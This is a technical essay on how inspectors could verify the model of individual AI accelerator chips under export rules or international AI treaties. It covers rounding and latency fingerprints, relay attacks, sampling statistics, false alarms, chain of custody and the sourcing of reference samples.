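A model-level fingerprint is a measured trait that all chips of one model share and chips of other models lack. The way a GPU rounds numbers is a candidate.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 each time and rounds it to 100, so the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

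*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives two reasons why GPUs of different generations produce different results. NVIDIA's software library may divide the same matrix multiplication differently on each generation, which changes the order of the additions. The tensor cores also have their own rounding behavior. The standard multiply-add instructions outside the tensor cores give identical results on every generation, so a test that used only these could not tell the generations apart.

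The tensor-core differences are precise enough to simulate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how an A100 aligns a group of products in a 26-bit window and drops any bits outside it. With separate profiles for the Ampere, Lovelace, Hopper and Blackwell generations, the researchers' program could predict every bit of a small language model's intermediate results.

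In a February 2026 paper, Monfared and colleagues proposed identifying GPUs by their rounding errors. The GPU runs a fixed series of matrix calculations in batches of different sizes, then condenses the rounding errors into a short code. They cite earlier studies as evidence that these errors are the same for chips of the same model but differ between models. They leave the method's error rates to future work and describe it as "not a secure binding".

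Rounding differences may also fail to distinguish models that share an architecture. The H100, H800 and H200 have the same tensor cores, so they should round identically when they run the same program. NVIDIA's library might order the additions differently on an H20, which has fewer processor units, but an owner could make an H100 use the H20's order.

The inspector also has to use the same software for every test. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), the programs that run a language model introduce their own rounding differences. A routine software update could therefore look like a change of chip.

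A correct rounding pattern does not prove which chip did the calculation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced tensor-core multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The method worked for the Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace generations in every test, across three number formats. An owner could use it to make an A100 server return an H100's answers. But simulation is slow, so the inspector should set a large calculation and a time limit that only the declared chip can meet.

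### Memory layout as a model-level trait

The time data takes to cross a chip can also reveal the chip's design. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each processor unit took to read 64 places spread evenly through the GPU's memory. The reads bypassed the cache, so the times depended on the distance to each place.

| Chip | Processor units | Pattern | Extra time to reach the other half |
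|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One group | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 clock cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74 | 30 clock cycles |

The B200's two groups correspond to its two dies. The H200 has only one die, but its cache is in two parts.

The table is based on one chip of each type, so it shows that the patterns differ but not how often the test would be wrong. The pattern also cannot tell all models apart. An H100 should match an H200 because they have the same die. The A100 has a cache in two parts, like the H100, so an inspector using this method would have to count the processor units to distinguish the two.

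### Recognizing one particular chip

A chip's fingerprint distinguishes it from others of the same model. Small manufacturing variations make some circuits slightly faster than others, and the maker disables different units on different dies. An inspector could use the resulting pattern to check that a module is the same one inspected last year. The pattern can identify the model only if someone recorded the pattern earlier, when the chip's identity was certain.

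In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recording chips' fingerprints before the chips are sold. They worry that an owner could extract a chip's secret key and use it elsewhere. A physical trait should be harder to copy than a key.

One fingerprinting program makes the chip's processor units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. A random number, called a seed, sets the delays and selects which part of each unit competes, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. If the inspector uses a new seed each time, the owner cannot reuse an earlier answer.

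Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight runs from each set of ten as the factory record and matched the other two against the records of all 24 chips. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a lower confidence limit of 98.5%.

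These results are promising for such a small experiment, but the task was easier than a real inspection. Every chip was in the register, so the program only had to pick the closest of 24 records. It would match a substitute from outside the register to its closest record too. To reject the substitute, the inspector needs a limit on how far a fingerprint may differ from the record, and an estimate of how often genuine chips exceed that limit. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot. They say researchers still need to test more chips and check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

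Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, used cache delays instead. They tested one L40, a data-center card with the same die design as the RTX 4090. Reading from its L2 cache took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on which streaming multiprocessor made the request and which part of the cache held the data.

This card and another L40 had almost identical average delays, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps of delay by unit had a correlation of only 0.63. A classification program told the two cards apart every time. The maps of average delay also stayed almost unchanged during an hour at full load.

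Two cards are enough to show that chips of one model can differ, but not how often two chips in a large hall would look alike. Alpay and Başaran suggest that part of the difference comes from which units NVIDIA disabled. An L40 has 142 of the die's 144 units switched on, so there are 10,296 possible pairs of disabled units. If all pairs were equally likely, a group of 200 L40s would have about an 86% chance of including two cards with the same pair. The inspector would then have to rely on manufacturing variations to tell those cards apart.

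The method may need changes for an H100. Alpay and Başaran cite earlier measurements in which the average delay was about the same for every unit of an A100 or H100, and delays differed only between particular units and parts of the cache, so an inspector would need the full map instead of one average per unit. The finer details also vary with how busy the chip is. A program trained on an idle L40 identified the right processor unit only 8.5% of the time when the card was under load. Training it on a loaded card raised this to 91.4%. Inspectors should therefore measure a chip under the same load as when they first recorded it.

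Alpay and Alpay published similar maps of two Blackwell chips in June 2026 and reported 100% accuracy in telling them apart. They classified 358 readings, one for each processor unit on the two chips. The chips were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so the experiment does not show that chips of the same model can be told apart. Their six-hour test of the RTX 5090 is more useful because it showed that the map stayed very stable under full load, with a typical variation of 0.09 cycles per unit.

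### Sorting chips by reflected radio waves

Researchers have also identified chips from outside the package by their electromagnetic backscatter, the part of a radio wave that a chip reflects (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, *A Novel Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel for Counterfeit IC Detection*). Transistors change how strongly the circuit reflects the wave when they switch on or off, so the reflection varies in step with the chip's clock, in a pattern that depends partly on the circuit's layout.

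In one study, researchers held a small transmitter and receiver near the chip and sent a steady 3 GHz signal. They measured the strength of the reflection at several multiples of the clock frequency and worked out the normal range for each from genuine samples. If any measurement from a suspect chip fell outside its range, they called the chip counterfeit.

The method detected all six counterfeit designs and raised no false alarms on a set of ten boards. But ten boards are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If all ten carried the genuine design, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

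The experiment was also quite unlike an accelerator inspection, because it used programmable chips loaded with the same encryption circuit in different layouts and positions. An H100 is far larger, varies its clock speed and sits under a metal heat sink that would block the signal. The method might show that some of a GPU's circuits never switch, but someone would first have to test it on genuine H100s and H20s. Even then, it would be hard to tell permanently disabled circuits from ones the owner had temporarily turned off.

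### When another chip answers

A signed report proves that a chip with a certain key answered the challenge, but not that this chip is in the module being inspected. An owner could put a dummy in the rack and forward the inspector's challenge, a fresh random number, to a genuine H100 in another country. The H100 would sign the number, and the owner's software would return the valid reply. This is called relaying. An owner who declares H100s as H20s could also use relaying, with one real H20 answering the challenges for every module in the hall.

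Individual fingerprints only partly prevent relaying. Alpay and Alpay argue that they prevent it because another chip cannot reproduce the recorded pattern. That stops an owner who moves the recorded chip and leaves a different one to answer, but the recorded chip can still answer from its new location. A map of delays is also only data, so an owner who controls the host can save the genuine map and send it again. Tee and Happel's changing seeds prevent such replays, but not a live relay.

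Timing can rule out a distant chip, because signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. The greatest possible distance is

½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

A reply that arrives after 0.79 milliseconds must come from within 79 km. Alpay and Alpay obtained that limit from the network test point nearest to a rented B200. Using all 168 test points, they placed the server within 44 km of its claimed location.

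The limit is much looser if the answer takes a long time to calculate. Tee and Happel's program runs for about 2.9 seconds. If the owner could make it 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to relay the challenge to a chip 2,900 km away. No practical network timing test would expose a relay within the building, since a signal takes only half a microsecond to reach a server 50 meters away and return.

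An inspector who has the module can prevent relaying more reliably by controlling its connections. As with speed tests, the best place to test it is the inspector's own server, with the sampled module as the only GPU and no network connection that the owner controls. For NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the server also needs a processor with a matching secure mode. The inspector can save the signed report and check the certificates later on another computer.

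If the module has to stay in the owner's server, the inspector should disconnect the network cables and remove the other seven modules or cut their power. Otherwise, a neighboring GPU could answer for the sampled one. The inspector can also remove the sampled module and send another challenge. If a valid answer still arrives, another chip is responding. A forger could also hide a small radio or a second chip inside the module, which an X-ray image might reveal.

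### Recording chips at the factory

Fingerprints are most useful if the maker records them before giving up control of the chip, a step called enrolment. NVIDIA already has a related process for its switch trays, the network equipment that connects GPUs in large systems. Its certificate authority at each manufacturing facility certifies the identity of individual devices. A factory could record a GPU's fingerprint when it certifies the GPU's key.

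Enrollment time depends on how many challenges the chip will face. Each challenge uses up one seed, because the owner could save the answer and reuse it. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, enrolling a chip for ten inspections would take about four minutes. Weekly remote checks for five years would need 260 seeds and about 1.7 hours per chip. The maker would also have to keep the recorded answers secret, since an owner who stole them could respond without the chip.

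It is too late to do this for chips already sold. Inspectors could record their fingerprints in the data center, but if the owner had already replaced an H100 with a weaker chip, inspectors would register the weaker chip's fingerprint as the H100's, and the chip would pass every later check. Inspectors would first have to establish each chip's model by other means. After that, the fingerprint could show whether the owner had swapped the chip between visits. Inspectors would have to enrol each replacement module separately.

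Hopper and Blackwell chips already in use are easier to authenticate than older ones because they have had signing keys since manufacture. Inspectors would need NVIDIA's table of keys and products, and the owner's permission to switch on attestation. The A100 and A800 predate NVIDIA's confidential computing, so they probably have no suitable key, although NVIDIA's list of attestation results also includes their architecture, Ampere, among those accepted. If these chips lack a key, nobody can add one later with the same assurance, because they have already been in the owner's hands.

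## Combining the tests on a sampled chip

A module declared as an H100 could be a dummy, an A100 with new markings, an H20, an H800 or a genuine H100. An inspector who samples one from a rack should use the fewest and gentlest tests that can identify it, because the operator needs the machine back in working order.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the expected result of each test under each explanation. A test distinguishes two explanations if their entries in its column differ. Speeds are peak rates in TFLOPS, and link bandwidths are in GB/s. The dummy is the most convincing kind, with a rejected H100 die inside.

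| Explanation | Label | Start-up | 16-bit speed | 64-bit speed | Links | Infrared image | Memory stacks | Signed identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Can match | Fails | None | None | None | GH100 | 5 | None |
| Remarked A100 | Can match | Works | 312 | 19.5 | 600 | GA100 | 5 | Probably none |
| H20 | Can match | Works | 148 | About 1 | 900 | GH100 | Probably 6 | H20 |
| H800 | Can match | Works | 989 | About 1 | 400 | GH100 | 5 | H800 |
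| Genuine H100 | Matches | Works | 989 | 67 | 900 | GH100 | 5 | H100 |

The signed identity distinguishes the most pairs of models, if NVIDIA shares a table matching keys to products. The 64-bit test would distinguish a genuine H100 from the other four models, but the figures for the H20 and H800 come from trade specifications that NVIDIA should confirm.

Without either, two speed tests can confirm an H100. Of the five, only the H100 and H800 can exceed 450 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and of those two, only the H100 can also exceed 400 GB/s on its links. Imaging costs more and separates fewer pairs. Among the working chips, infrared imaging can distinguish only the A100 from the others, and counting the memory stacks can distinguish only the H20.

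### From the rack to a verdict

The inspector should start with the cheapest and least harmful tests. The times below are rough estimates.

1. Draw a serial number at random, find the module and keep it in sight from then on. Compare its label with the number it reports electronically. This takes a few minutes. A mismatch needs an explanation, but a match settles nothing, so the inspection continues either way.
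2. Unplug the server's network cables and restart it from the inspector's own drive (15 minutes). If the module doesn't respond, try it in another server. A module that fails there too is a dummy or a broken chip, and the inspector can stop and record that it is not a working H100.
3. Run the matrix and memory tests on all eight modules at once (10 minutes). Testing them together makes it hard for a strong module to do a weak neighbor's work, because the total would be too low.
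4. Measure the links between every pair of modules, and the speed of 64-bit arithmetic (5 minutes).
5. Switch off the other modules and ask the sampled one for a signed report (15 minutes).
6. If the results are low or contradict each other, remove the heat sink, compare the capacitors with a photograph of a genuine package and take an infrared image (two hours or more).
7. Send the module to a laboratory for an X-ray (several days, including transport).
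8. Open the chip and destroy it.

Most genuine modules should get through the first five steps within an hour, without any disassembly. If the server has no processor that supports signed reports, the inspector can stop after step 4 and conclude that the module performs at least as well as an H100. A 141 GB H200 would also pass the speed tests, but the memory test would normally reveal its extra capacity.

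Combining tests is most useful when a reading is too low. For example, a module that reaches only 290 TFLOPS at 16 bits can't be an H20, whose limit is 148, so it is either an A100 or a slowed H100. Repeating the multiplication with 8-bit floating-point numbers distinguishes the two, because only the H100 speeds up.

A module that reaches only 130 TFLOPS could be an H20, or a faulty H100 or A100. To find out, the inspector tries to load 90 GB of random data into its memory, which only an H20 has room for.

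If a module reaches 700 TFLOPS but its links carry only 400 GB/s, the inspector can measure its 64-bit speed to tell whether it is an H800 or an H100 with damaged links. In all three cases, the inspector gets an answer without opening anything.

### A module declared as an H20

The inspector now has to look for a chip that is stronger than declared. The first steps are the same, and a 16-bit reading well above 148 TFLOPS ends the inspection, because no H20 with its limits in place can reach it. A low reading doesn't rule out a better chip that the owner has slowed.

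However, the H20 has more memory than the standard 80 GB H100, and firmware changes cannot add memory. The inspector switches off the neighboring modules, loads 90 GB of random data and has the chip read all of it. An H20 can do this in about 23 milliseconds. An H100 would have to keep at least 10 GB in the host computer, and fetching that at 64 GB/s would take about 156 milliseconds. The neighboring modules must be off because an H100 could store the 10 GB in one of them and fetch it in 22 milliseconds while reading its own memory.

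This test rules out the 80 GB H100, however well its owner has disguised it, but not the H200, which exceeds the H20 in both memory and throughput. To make an H200 pass, its owner would probably need altered firmware that hides some of its memory and slows only its matrix arithmetic.

A signed report should expose altered firmware unless the owner has broken the chip's secure startup or can load genuine H20 firmware onto an H200. Imaging probably cannot distinguish the two models. The remaining options are NVIDIA's table of keys and an examination of the fuses. Without either, the verdict should be "consistent with an H20, but possibly a disguised H200".

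### How many modules to test

Let f be the fraction of modules that the owner has substituted, and s the sensitivity of the inspector's tests. A module drawn at random is both substituted and caught with probability f × s. If the inspector draws n modules from a large inventory, the probability of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f s)^n.

With 5% of the modules substituted and 60 drawn, a perfect test gives

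1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

If the test catches only half of the substitutes, the probability falls to

1 − 0.975^60 = 78%.

To get back to 95%, the inspector would need to draw 119 modules, about twice as many. At a sensitivity of 10%, the inspector would need almost 600. Improving a poor test therefore often takes less work than enlarging the sample.

The formula assumes that each draw is independent, which may not hold for modules in the same server. Testing 64 modules in eight servers is less work than testing 64 modules in 64 servers, but an owner who replaces modules will probably replace all eight in a server, or the whole server. If 5% of servers are false, a sample of eight servers includes a false one only 34% of the time, however many modules the inspector tests in each. The inspector should draw 60 servers and treat any tests of the other seven modules in each as extra checks that don't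 count toward the sample size.

### What to do about false alarms

Suppose the test wrongly fails 1% of genuine modules. Among 60 genuine modules, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^60 = 45%.

An inspectorate that accused an owner after every failed test would make a false accusation in nearly half of its visits to honest sites.

The number of failures helps tell the two situations apart. Sixty genuine modules would produce three or more false alarms only about 2% of the time, whereas an inventory with 5% substitutes would produce three true alarms on average. A single failure is much harder to interpret, because the chance that the failed module is a substitute depends on how common substitutes are. If the test catches every substitute, that chance is 84% when 5% of modules are substitutes and 33% when only 0.5% are.

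The inspector should therefore follow a failure with a different kind of test before drawing any conclusion. If the second test also fails 1% of genuine modules, and for unrelated reasons, only one genuine module in 10,000 will fail both. In a sample of 60 genuine modules, the chance that at least one fails both is 0.6%. Requiring both failures reduces sensitivity, since two tests that each catch 90% of substitutes will both catch only 81%.

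If a failure on either test counts as an alarm, two independent tests that each have a sensitivity of 50% would together catch 75% of substitutes. This raises the probability of detection in the example from 78% to 90%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm at an honest site from 45% to 70%. Running a cheap first test that flags too many modules, then a more specific test on the flagged modules, usually works better than either rule alone.

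### Why more chips cannot cure a blind spot

A test with 50% sensitivity may have an even chance of catching any substitute, as when a tired inspector overlooks half of the bad markings, or it may always catch one kind of substitute and never another. For example, an infrared image should always expose an A100 declared as an H100, but never an H800 declared as an H100.

In the first case, every extra module gives the inspector another chance of detection, and the 78% above applies. In the second, suppose the inspector thinks the owner is equally likely to have used A100s or H800s. Testing 60 modules then gives a 95% chance of detection if the substitutes are A100s and no chance if they are H800s, or about 48% overall. Testing 600 modules would raise the chance to nearly 100% in the first case but only to about 50% in the second. The chance in the second case would be even lower if the owner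 knew the test and chose H800s to evade it.

A second test helps only if it can detect what the first one misses. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. X-rays, infrared images and acoustic scans share a weakness, because none of them is likely to distinguish an H800 from an H100, whereas a link test can.

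*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It points out that there is no known way to prove that an advanced chip is compliant without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical, so even a state that tests dozens of chips has no guarantee about the others. The warning is mainly about hidden circuits and backdoors, which can be tiny, but it also applies to same-die variants, which may differ by only a few fuses.

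They also explain that random inspection can constrain a cheat who has to modify a lot of hardware, but not one who needs only a single modified chip, for example to steal data from inside a secure cluster. An owner who wants to hide computing power has to modify a lot of hardware, because a single hidden H100 is of little use and they would have to substitute hundreds.

### Keeping hold of the sample

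The test results can't be generalized to the inventory if the owner can influence which module the inspector examines. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a procedure in which inspectors choose chips at random from the declared list of identifiers and the operator gives them access. Because an operator might claim that the chosen chips have just left for another site, Baker suggests a minimum period for which a facility must keep chips after receiving them. Inspectors would also watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it.

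Short notice makes substitution harder. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can carry out some inspections on two hours' notice in countries that have accepted its stricter rules, compared with 24 hours under the older ones. Two hours might be enough to change the labels on a few servers, but not to bring several hundred real H100s back from another country.

Once the inspector has chosen a module, both sides want proof that it has not been swapped. The inspector fears that the owner will swap it, and the owner fears that the inspector will swap it and then make an accusation. They can guard against both cheaply by sealing the module in a container with glitter glue. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so each side can photograph the seal before transport and check it against the photograph on arrival. Harack and colleagues mention glitter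 and photographs as a way to identify chips in a registry that inspectors rarely update, and the same method would suit a sample in transit.

The owner's representative should be able to watch the laboratory tests. If a module fails, a second laboratory should repeat the decisive test before anyone destroys the evidence.

### Secrets and downtime

Operators have good reasons to keep inspectors away from running machines, which hold customers' data and the weights of valuable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, and lists leaks of sensitive information among the proposal's risks.

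Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Their extreme example is Saddam Hussein's obstruction of United Nations weapons inspectors, which they attribute partly to his fear that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security services to attack him. They argue that the tradeoff disappears if a method shows compliance and reveals nothing else.

Identifying a module comes fairly close to that ideal, because the tests don't need any of the operator's data. The GPU's memory loses its contents when the power is off, and the operator can remove the server's storage drives before the inspector starts it. The operator will want to check that the inspector's program doesn't spy, so the two sides can agree on the code in advance and let the inspector choose the random numbers and matrix sizes on the day. Afterwards, the inspector takes away a short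 list of measurements and leaves the drive behind.

Images show NVIDIA's design rather than the operator's data, so NVIDIA would have to agree to them and might insist that they never leave a jointly guarded laboratory.

The chips' location can be secret. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist any scheme that reveals where all their chips are. Under the random return requests in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, inspectors would stay out of the hall, but they could not watch the module from the moment it is selected.

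Downtime is a smaller obstacle. Taking 60 eight-GPU servers offline for an hour each loses 480 GPU-hours, worth $1,440 at the rental price of $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. A team would need more than a week to test the servers one at a time, but could finish in a day by testing ten at once. If the servers are working together on a training run, the inspector can choose and seal the modules first, then wait until the run next saves its progress before testing them. Sealing them first prevents the operator from swapping any, and waiting for the save means little work is lost.

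### Which chips to destroy

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Destroying a sample of 60 would cost nearly $1.9 million. Destroying two would be affordable, but if 5% of the inventory were substitutes, a random sample of two would include one only about 10% of the time. Destructive tests are therefore a poor way to search for substitutes and make more sense for settling a dispute over a module that has already failed other tests.

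They could also establish what a model's circuits can do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a treaty party that suspects a chip's designer of publishing false specifications. The party could check the specifications approximately by comparing new chips with known ones. For a precise answer, it could open a randomly chosen chip, scan its layers, and work out from the circuits how many operations the chip can do per clock cycle. It would have to measure the clock speed separately, for instance from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

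Scanning one chip layer by layer is slow, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a separate copy of the chip for each layer, all at the same time. An advanced chip can have up to 100 layers, so at $31,000 per H100 this could use up about $3.1 million worth of chips. That may be acceptable once per model, but not at every visit. The scan would also count disabled units, so it would overstate the number of working units in an H20 unless the laboratory also read the fuses.

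### Where genuine samples come from

Nearly every test compares the module with a genuine one, and the obvious source of a genuine module is its manufacturer. Relying on the manufacturer works well enough when BIS inspects American exports, but it is more awkward under a treaty between the United States and China, because one side may distrust NVIDIA.

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American data center that has declared its chips as H20s. If NVIDIA had secretly supplied a faster chip as the reference H20, faster chips in the data center would pass as H20s. When American inspectors visit a Chinese site, a doctored reference could instead make correctly declared chips look like substitutes. The United States would have the same problem with reference chips from China's own chip makers.

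The parties can make such manipulation difficult by getting reference samples from several sources. They could buy some on the open market through intermediaries and draw others at random from both countries' data centers. Chips that NVIDIA sold before the negotiations began are especially useful, because the company could hardly have prepared them for this purpose. If all these chips give the same results as the samples NVIDIA supplied, the reference is unlikely to have been doctored. If the results differ, the parties will know about the problem before the first inspection.

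Both sides should measure the samples together, then each keep half of them under joint seal. At 30 chips per model, the number used in the earlier pass-mark example, the H100 samples would cost a little under $1 million. The two sides could use the same chips for years, as long as they add samples from later production periods.

Signed reports need a different kind of reference, a list of expected firmware codes, which NVIDIA normally supplies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could instead create the list jointly by simulating a correct startup on a computer that protects both sides' secrets. NVIDIA would then no longer control the expected codes, though the inspectors would still depend on it for the keys in the chips.

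### What the treaty proposals leave open

Researchers who study AI treaties generally consider physical inspection one of the most practical methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* states that inspections "could be implemented immediately", given access to the data centers, and argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. In its proposal, inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave.

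Ansari classes on-site inspection as "currently deployable", the highest of four grades, and reports that Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centers. The entry describes no method for identifying a chip's model, but it mentions a much stricter standard, the top level of an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware samples. Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The two ratings don't conflict, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can prove what the chips are.

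Baker's 2023 proposal describes the most detailed inspections. States would declare the location, identifier and technical specifications of every advanced AI chip. Inspectors would check one random sample to see whether the chips are present and another to see whether anyone has tampered with them, possibly during the same visit. Baker tentatively considers these inspections highly reliable when combined with cameras and other measures. The proposal is meant to show that verification is possible, not to recommend a policy.

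Both checks would miss an owner who declares an H100 as an H20 under the chip's real serial number. The chip is present and nobody has tampered with it, so it passes. To catch the owner, inspectors would have to compare the declared specifications with the maker's records or measure the chip, and Baker does not say how they would do either.

Baker also compares the workload with the IAEA's, which was about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and only some of those had advanced AI chips. Visiting 1,000 sites once a year and testing 60 servers per visit would mean 60,000 server tests a year. That is feasible if most tests take an hour and need only a drive and a clock, but not if every test needs a technician to remove a heat sink and a laboratory to take an X-ray.

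Whether a site is legal can depend on which chip model it holds. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent computing power, outside monitored facilities. If the agreement measured equivalence by TPP, an owner could keep up to 106 H20s unmonitored. If those chips were really H100s, the owner would have more than six times the permitted computing power.
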